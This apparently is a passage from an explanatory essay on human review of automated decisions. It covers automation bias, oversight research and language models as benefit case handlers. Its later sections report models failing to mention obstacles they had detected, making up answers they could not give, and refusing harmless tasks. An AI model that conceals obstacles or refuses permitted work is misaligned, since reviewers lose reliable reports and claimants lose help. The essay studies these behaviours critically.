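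For someone in Dan's position, the most important figure is the time it takes to restore a payment. The council should count from the day the money stopped, because counting from the day of the complaint leaves out the weeks when he didn't know what had happened or couldn't get through on the phone. It should also publish more than one figure. If nine people wait three days and one waits 200, the median is three days and the mean is about 23, and a reader couldn't tell from either that somebody went more than six months without money.

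## How often reviewers catch the errors

Southtown's reviewers, who missed nine errors in ten, are invented, but researchers have studied real reviewers in courts, hospitals, schools and a child-welfare hotline. Their results range from encouraging to dismal, depending partly on whether the reviewers had relevant information that the system lacked. Dan's reviewer could correct his case because she opened the photo and asked where he slept. With only the fields on her screen, she would have been doing the same task as the software with the same information.

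Psychologists have compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas since the middle of the 20th century, and a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of research. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report that statistical models have usually outperformed experts in decades of such studies. They add that people who can see a model's prediction may improve, but still tend to do worse than the model alone.

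### Trusting a system too much or too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the system raised no alert. She makes an error of commission if she acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by stopping Dan's payment over the £8,450 when she could open the photo with one click. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, where pilots relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

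*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, even after rigorous training. The bias also seems to get worse as automation improves and leaves people less to do. The researchers examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about automation bias. Most of the evidence comes from other settings, so applying it to a benefits office takes some guesswork.

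Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override an algorithm needlessly. Some people stop following an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it is still more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Others put too much trust in their own information. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly for this reason. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so the same reviewer could have both problems.

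According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias concerns tasks where a person could in principle find out the truth, such as diagnosing a fault, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do. Benefits agencies face both kinds of task. A reviewer can check whether Dan has £8,450, but nobody can check whether a claimant will hide a job next year.

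### Reviewers with no extra information

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system going wrong. Thirty practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, which the researchers described as 96% accurate in earlier tests. The system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

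Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each block contained the same ten recordings in a different order, so harder recordings can't explain the drop. The system's answer was always wrong in the last block, so 58% accuracy means participants accepted a wrong answer 42% of the time. They did so even though the researchers had added a clue by making the picture of the sound no longer match the audio. Afterwards, only six people mentioned that the system had become less reliable, but 18 said they had noticed when the researchers asked directly about changes.

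Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the system's. The researchers expected this to help because people who have already formed a view should find it easier to disagree. The accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, but in the last three blocks participants' answers were less accurate after they saw the system's. In the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so the result is better evidence that judging first is unreliable as a remedy than that it does harm. Green, whose criticism of human oversight comes up below, cites earlier experiments in which judging first helped.

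As the system deteriorated, participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt their own judgement.

Besides the recording, the doctors knew only the patient's sex and age group and where on the chest the recording was made. They could not examine the patient or look up a blood pressure. The trial therefore shows how poorly people can detect a malfunction from the same evidence as the system, but it does not show how well they would do with a patient in the room. Many reviewers do work from the same evidence as the system. Michigan's fraud investigators, for instance, worked from the same averaged wage figures as MiDAS.

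Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

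| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on those cases could easily conclude that novices were as reliable as veterans.

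In both experiments a person had to interpret a difficult sound or image. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. They told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm, then asked them all to give their own grade.

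Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an algorithm had given it. Their grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label increased this gap by 22%. With the lenient grade, the average gap was almost 2 points and the label made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

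Labelling the suggested grade as a machine's was a smaller problem than the suggestion itself. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, and could work out the right grade by counting, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place. But they corrected wrongly low grades less when they believed a machine had suggested them, which matters for adverse decisions because a wrongly low grade resembles a wrongly refused benefit. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

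In optional comments at the end, three in four of the teachers who expressed reservations about AI grading raised moral or ethical concerns, chiefly that AI can't take individual circumstances into account. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties, and a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. The experiment included no such facts, so it could not test whether teachers would have used them well.

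Reviewers also differ in natural ability. Police often rely on a person to confirm a match proposed by face recognition software, and that person may have only the same two photos to go on. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition and compared pairs of faces. Their skill varied widely. According to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, the more skilled people agreed with the software's judgements at least 15% more often.

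The study measured people's agreement with six systems, not how often they corrected a wrong match. It still gives another reason not to judge reviewers by how often they override the software, since those who agree most with good software may be the best at the task. David Dobolyi, the lead researcher, argues that an organisation needs to measure how good a person is at a task, as it would with an AI model. A police force could test its officers on pairs of photos with known answers before letting them confirm a match.

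### Reviewers who knew more

Giving reviewers the context of a case can affect how well they decide. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

The best evidence of reviewers compensating for wrong scores in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that computed a score from 1 to 20 using public records on the family, including earlier contact with child welfare services, the criminal justice system and public benefits programs. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the investigation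 as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

For more than a year, some of the scores used wrong data because of a fault. Database queries returned zeros for events that had happened, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

The screeners often compensated when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The outcomes support their judgement, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that range whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. When a family should have carried the mandatory mark, screeners sent the call for investigation at about the same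 rate whatever score they saw.

The screeners did less well when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory mark, and 57% of those marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. Some of the calls with inflated scores may have deserved investigation for other reasons, but the screeners seem to have been better at spotting a child in danger than at sparing a family an unnecessary visit.

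De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the success to the information available to the screeners. The screeners had heard the call, which the score did not include. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the correct history that the tool had counted as zero.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't separate these causes. The "correct" score is the one the tool should have produced, which may differ from the child's true risk, and most of the errors were small. All the screeners whose behaviour might explain the result had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might be less inclined to question it. Screeners overrode many wrong scores, but their overrides do not appear to have exposed the fault, which was discovered only some time after the tool was introduced.

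College advisers collect context as part of their job. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University that followed 1,037 students who started in 2016. About half received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at academic risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and chose from a list of 20 actions to record what they did, such as correcting a student's timetable or recommending career counselling.

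Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swapping test that Alur and colleagues had used on emergency doctors. They compared students who looked alike in the data to find adviser actions that were still connected with later grades or persistence, and found five. From this, they estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information outside the algorithm's data. The advisers often mentioned money problems, family circumstances and career plans in their notes, which fits this explanation.

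Passing the test is necessary for showing expertise but doesn't prove it, because the action itself may have changed the student's results. One or two of the 20 actions could also pass by chance. The researchers had no record of the algorithm's past risk predictions, so they could not tell when an adviser had disagreed with it, let alone whether she had been right to.

The programme as a whole did help at Georgia State, where graduation after six years was 7% higher among the students who received it. But ten other institutions ran the same trial without a significant benefit. If the programme worked mainly because the advisers knew their students, another university can't get that knowledge by buying the software.

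### Why extra information is not enough

Bail judges also have information that an algorithm lacks, and most of them use it badly. Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. The judges receive a recommendation based on a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence.

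Comparing judges with the algorithm is hard because defendants released by a lenient judge will commit more misconduct than those released by a strict judge of equal skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

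Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from defendants with similar scores whose cases had gone to other judges. This is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, but it still requires some extrapolation. Several other methods gave similar results.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. Almost 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more people missing court or facing a new arrest for every 1,000 released.

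Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information from outside the algorithm. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the less successful ones to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it makes sense, because some of the context the system lacks is irrelevant to the case, and a reviewer who acts on it adds an error.

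The 90% figure does not apply directly to a benefits office. The bail judges had one permitted aim, so releasing a mother to look for housing counted as a mistake if she then missed her hearing. A benefits reviewer may be allowed to consider hardship for its own sake. She can also settle many questions by checking a payslip, whereas a judge has to predict what a defendant will do. Still, the study is a strong reason not to assume that discretion improves decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from hiring, where managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse staff.

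Reviewers sometimes agree with an algorithm for reasons other than inattention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that judges may expect less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed official advice.

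Making reviewers answer for their decisions is a popular remedy, and Zerilli and colleagues report that people use algorithms more carefully when they are held accountable. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, while misconduct barely changed. Reviewers under that kind of scrutiny learn which mistake the public will notice, and a person wrongly kept in jail attracts less attention than one who reoffends. An agency that wants accountability to improve accuracy has to check its reviewers' refusals as closely as their approvals.

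### Whether review makes bad systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments have relied on human review without evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

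Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem if they tend to override the system in the wrong cases. To meet requirements for meaningful involvement, reviewers usually have to understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

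His second argument is that review can make matters worse. Suppose the public objects to an inaccurate system. The agency promises that a person will check every result, the objections die down, and the system goes into use. If the person can't catch the errors, the harm continues, but the agency is under less pressure to fix or abandon the system, and managers can blame the reviewer.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and insisted that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. HMRC is open to the same criticism. It insisted that staff had suspended each family's payments by hand, but it had earlier told them to leave the payroll check until last.

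A court can make this mistake too. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

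He would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would first explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. He would assume that human oversight does not work unless the agency shows otherwise, so an agency that planned to rely on reviewers would have to test how well they do, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how people used the algorithm once it was running.

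One obvious objection to removing people is that unrecorded facts could then no longer reach the decision. An agency can add a field for a circumstance it has foreseen, but Binns's case for human judgement rests on circumstances nobody foresaw. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny results to make a similar argument against full automation. Because technical faults are always possible and every statistical model makes mistakes, they would rather improve people's ability to find errors than remove them from the process.

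This is a good argument against automating everything, but Green does not propose that. He explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight, and he would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people. He objects to agencies that treat the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety. The Allegheny study supports both sides to some extent, because it shows that people can compensate for a faulty system and is the sort of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

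Zerilli and colleagues go further than Green by recommending that people be barred from changing software's output where the software is clearly better at the task. This recommendation fits the bail results, but it would be dangerous if it also stopped reviewers from supplying new facts. A clerk has no reason to overrule a program's sum because she feels it is too high, but if she learns that one of the amounts belongs to a different month, she must be able to correct it and have the program recalculate.

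Green's burden of proof is reasonable as long as the test resembles the real job. If an agency gives 100 reviewers the same ten fields as its software and they make the decisions worse, it has learned only that they are poor at second-guessing the software from those fields. To test whether they can correct digital rigidity, the agency would have to use cases where the decisive fact is in a letter or known only to the claimant, let the reviewers read the letter and phone the claimant, and count both the errors they catch and the correct decisions they spoil.

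## Language models as case handlers

A reviewer who reads letters and phones claimants costs money, and a language model can now do some of the same work. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies to whatever it receives, and current ones can also read photographs and scans. Given the rail passenger's form and letter, the model could take her address from the top of the letter and compare the 4800 with the price of her ticket. If the two didn't match, it could email her to ask, even if no programmer had foreseen her particular mistake.

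The model would still have only the documents it received. HMRC told its staff to check payroll last, so a model following the same instructions would have had little except the travel match. The company's instructions can also rule out exceptions. If they require refusing every claim with an empty address box, a model that follows them will refuse the passenger's claim even after reading her address elsewhere.

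Context can also disappear after the model has read it. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks what it calls decision models, which read free text but choose from fixed answers. In its example, a customer writes that payouts have been failing for three days and the rent is due tomorrow. The model's output records only which team should handle the message, whether it is urgent, and how upset the customer is. "Billing, yes, angry" is a fair summary, but it omits the rent, the detail a person would act on. Marta's form lost context in the same way, one step earlier. The organisation can avoid this loss by passing the message along with the answers.

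### Reading the amount

Dan lost his payments because software turned £84.50 into £8,450. A language model would probably make this mistake less often than older scanning software, but it would still make it sometimes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

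The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Mistakes cluster on particular questions, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets 16 in a row right more often than the roughly 61% (0.97¹⁶) expected if mistakes were spread evenly at random. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. A council that runs a model twice on Dan's photo and compares the results will therefore catch some misreadings, but others will be repeated and look confirmed.

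Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in pictures was among the hardest tasks for the models, though it was among the easiest for people. More computing time for reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. In 40% of the failures, the answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element. An amount with one wrong digit can easily pass a range check.

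These percentages don't give the error rate for bank statements, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and used many AI-generated pictures. A sharp photo of a printed balance is probably easier. But the clustering is a good reason to keep simple validation checks, such as comparing this month's balance with last month's, even if the model rarely makes a mistake.

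### Guessing and leaving things out

When a claimant's file has no figure for her partner's income, a good clerk asks for it, but a language model may make up a plausible one. Artificial Analysis measures something similar with a test of factual knowledge in which a model can decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model tried to answer, out of those it could not answer correctly. The GPT figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

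| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 20. A benefits office should prefer the second, even though it gives fewer correct answers, because a person can follow up a question the model declines to answer, whereas a wrong figure looks like any other in the record. The office also cannot assume that an upgrade will make a model less likely to guess. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) points out that Carbon guesses more than Argon,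 although it is much better at coding and office work.

The test covers general knowledge, and a model that guesses at history questions may still leave the income field blank when a payslip is missing. A council can check this by removing one payslip from each of 100 old files and counting how often the model fills in a figure anyway.

A related problem is that a model may run into an obstacle and not report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's safety report, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had detected the obstacles they failed to report. On most other tests of this kind, the new models did about as well as the old one. Artificial Analysis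 also found that, in one coding test, Sol left key facts out of its answers more often than its predecessor.

When a language model handles a case, an unreported failure could be worse than a blank field. Suppose a claimant attaches three payslips and one won't open. If the model writes "income confirmed from payslips", the reviewer has no reason to look for the third. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. A council could add similar instructions, but it should also use ordinary software to list which files opened, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the model's report.

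### Precedent and sympathy

Even when the facts are complete and correct, somebody has to decide whether they justify an exception. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compares OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with judges on a version of this problem. Posner and Saran gave the model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Other researchers had already given the same case to professional judges and students.

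Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students had behaved the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran then reworded the instructions in several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Their newer paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 against 61 US federal judges. In the case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is hurt in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side was, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare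 to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a firm rule, though the difference could have been due to chance.

A Washington Post column, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the first result shows the judges to be either fallible or wiser. Posner is wary of treating strict rule-following as a strength. He said in his lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In his view, models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions, but not the motives and institutional pressures that also shape decisions.

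Neither experiment shows that a model would be rigid in the sense of ignoring context relevant to a benefit claim. The defendant's good character had no bearing on the legal question, so nothing relevant was lost by ignoring it. A council would likewise want a case handler to ignore how likeable Marta sounds. It would also need to know whether the model applies a hardship clause when the law contains one, which neither experiment tested.

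They do suggest that in the Dutch childcare cases, a model that followed precedent as closely as GPT-4o did would have charged the mother with €500 missing the full €10,800 until the court changed its reading in October 2019, and €450 after that. It could have cited rulings to support both decisions. The human judges were capable of sympathy, but they had not protected her either.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are well behind current models, and a newer one might respond better to instructions about when to depart from a rule. Anyone counting on this should repeat the experiment with the model they plan to use.

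### Rules and judgement in a model's own conduct

Companies that train language models face the same choice between rules and judgement when they decide how a model should behave. Anthropic explains its choice in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It accepts that rules are predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that a model is harder to talk out of following them. But it generally prefers judgement, because rules don't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic.

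OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, relies more on ranking instructions. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a service on the model, then those of the person using it. Below these are defaults that developers and users can change. The Model Spec asks the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

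Both documents give a council that builds a claims service considerable authority over the model. Anthropic compares a business's instructions to a manager's, which an employee would follow without being given a reason as long as a legitimate one was plausible. If the council tells the model to refuse claims without an address, the model will probably do so, much as a new clerk would. This is mostly desirable, because a council could not be accountable for a model that invented its own exceptions to housing law. But it means the council has to write the exceptions, or at least instruct the model to send an applicant's unusual reasons to a person. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should still tell people like Dan what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and the council can't switch this protection off.

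#### Refusing harmless requests

Safety rules can themselves be over-inclusive. Anthropic's constitution warns against treating a request as harmful because of its superficial features, but Claude models still sometimes refuse harmless tasks. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals on their easy questions:

| Model | Attempts refused | Question groups affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
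| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| All Google and OpenAI models tested | 0% | 0% |

The researchers did not identify what triggered these refusals. Since the tasks were harmless puzzles, a safety filter most likely reacted to something in the wording or the picture, regardless of what the person was asking for. YouTube's video makers had a similar complaint. The newer Fable refused about a third as often as the older one, so the problem can shrink between versions.

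Loosening the rules has a drawback too. OpenAI adjusted the conditions under which its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after tests showed that the models had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz summarises. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports the company's warning that stricter cybersecurity safeguards may interfere with some security research and testing. A researcher who wants to fix a weakness can send the same request as a criminal who wants to exploit it, and the sender's purpose may not be clear from the message.

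A benefits office receives letters about violent partners, addiction and suicidal thoughts. Any of these subjects might trigger a filter, and the people who write about them are often the ones who most need someone to read the whole letter. If the model returns no answer, the office's software should immediately send the letter to a person, and it should never record the model's refusal as a denial of the claim.

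### A model first and a person behind it

The best argument for using a language model is that it can read every document in every case. An agency that can afford to have staff review 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions could have a model read the letters and attachments in all of them. The model would search for facts missing from the data fields, send the applicant questions about contradictions, and pass doubtful cases to a reviewer with the relevant page open. Doing this before a refusal went out would help people who never appeal. The agency could let the model approve straightforward claims but require a person to make every adverse decision.

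Posner and Saran (2025) likewise conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgement in courts, not replace it. Private disputes may move faster. In the lecture, Posner mentioned an arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association, one of several AI systems intended to make decisions much cheaper.

Swedish officials also saw many benefits in AI that helped them with their work, but they objected to leaving complex decisions to it, partly because they could not follow how a fully automated system reached its result. Jenny Eriksson Lundström, a researcher at Uppsala University, interviewed them about automated decisions and describes the results in the university's *Complex decisions require human skills*. She argues that an agency must be able to explain every decision and show what it was based on. Her study covers what officials think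 and do, and does not measure how often a model or an official decides correctly.

A model's fluent explanation may not satisfy that requirement. Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. A reviewer should therefore check the reasons against the documents. If the model writes that Dan has too much money, the reviewer needs to see the photo of his bank statement.

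#### Shared blind spots

A human reviewer is a useful backup only if she notices errors that the model misses. Suppose an agency wrongly proposes to refuse 1,000 claims. A model reads them all and misses 30% of the errors, and a reviewer then examines every case. If she also misses 30%, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 90 wrong refusals remain (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.3). If she reads the model's summary first and misses 80% of the errors that it missed, 240 remain, even though she is just as skilled.

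In tests of reading images, Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of task people found hard tended to be easy for models, and the reverse, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of task. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. But the models often failed on the same question as one another. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A person is therefore likely to be a better backup than a second model for checking an amount in a photo, provided that she looks at the photo.

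Legal analysis may be different, because no photo can settle the matter. Coan and Surden (2025), writing about judges who consult language models, warn that the analysis seems neutral and objective, and that decision-makers could easily miss what is built into it. If a model assumes that "living in the area" requires a tenancy and bases its summary on that assumption, the reviewer may never consider where Dan sleeps. Automation bias makes this more likely, since she has to question an argument that looks complete.

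Asking the same person to look again is only a partial remedy. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 study of everyday reasoning, gave people a second try at questions they had got wrong, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so some of the mistakes were more than momentary slips.

Reviewers' decisions can also be inconsistent, so they aren't a fixed standard for judging the model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that human examiners are unreliable. In one set of British medical examinations, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In a study of programming courses, 28 graders using the same marking scheme barely agreed with each other, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work twice. If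 a model and a reviewer disagree about Dan, an agency can't assume that the model is wrong.

#### Testing the pair before using it

An agency should therefore compare both with independently established answers. It could take 500 past cases with their letters and photos, have experienced staff contact the people concerned and settle each case, and then run the model several times on every one. It should also reword some of the letters without changing the facts. Artificial Analysis similarly moves or rewords a question's options, or negates the question, and gives a model no credit if its preferred answer changes.

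The company's main score would also suit a first reviewer, because it rewards a model for being unsure when it is wrong. If p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5. A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% confidence but about 35 at 55%, because an agency could have sent the less confident answer to a person. The score can't penalise a model for lacking a fact that isn't in the file, so some test cases should depend on a fact only the claimant knows, to test whether the model asks for it.

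Finally, the agency should have reviewers decide some cases with the model's notes and others without them. If reviewers catch fewer errors with the notes, the agency could still use the model to find doubtful cases but show reviewers only the original documents.
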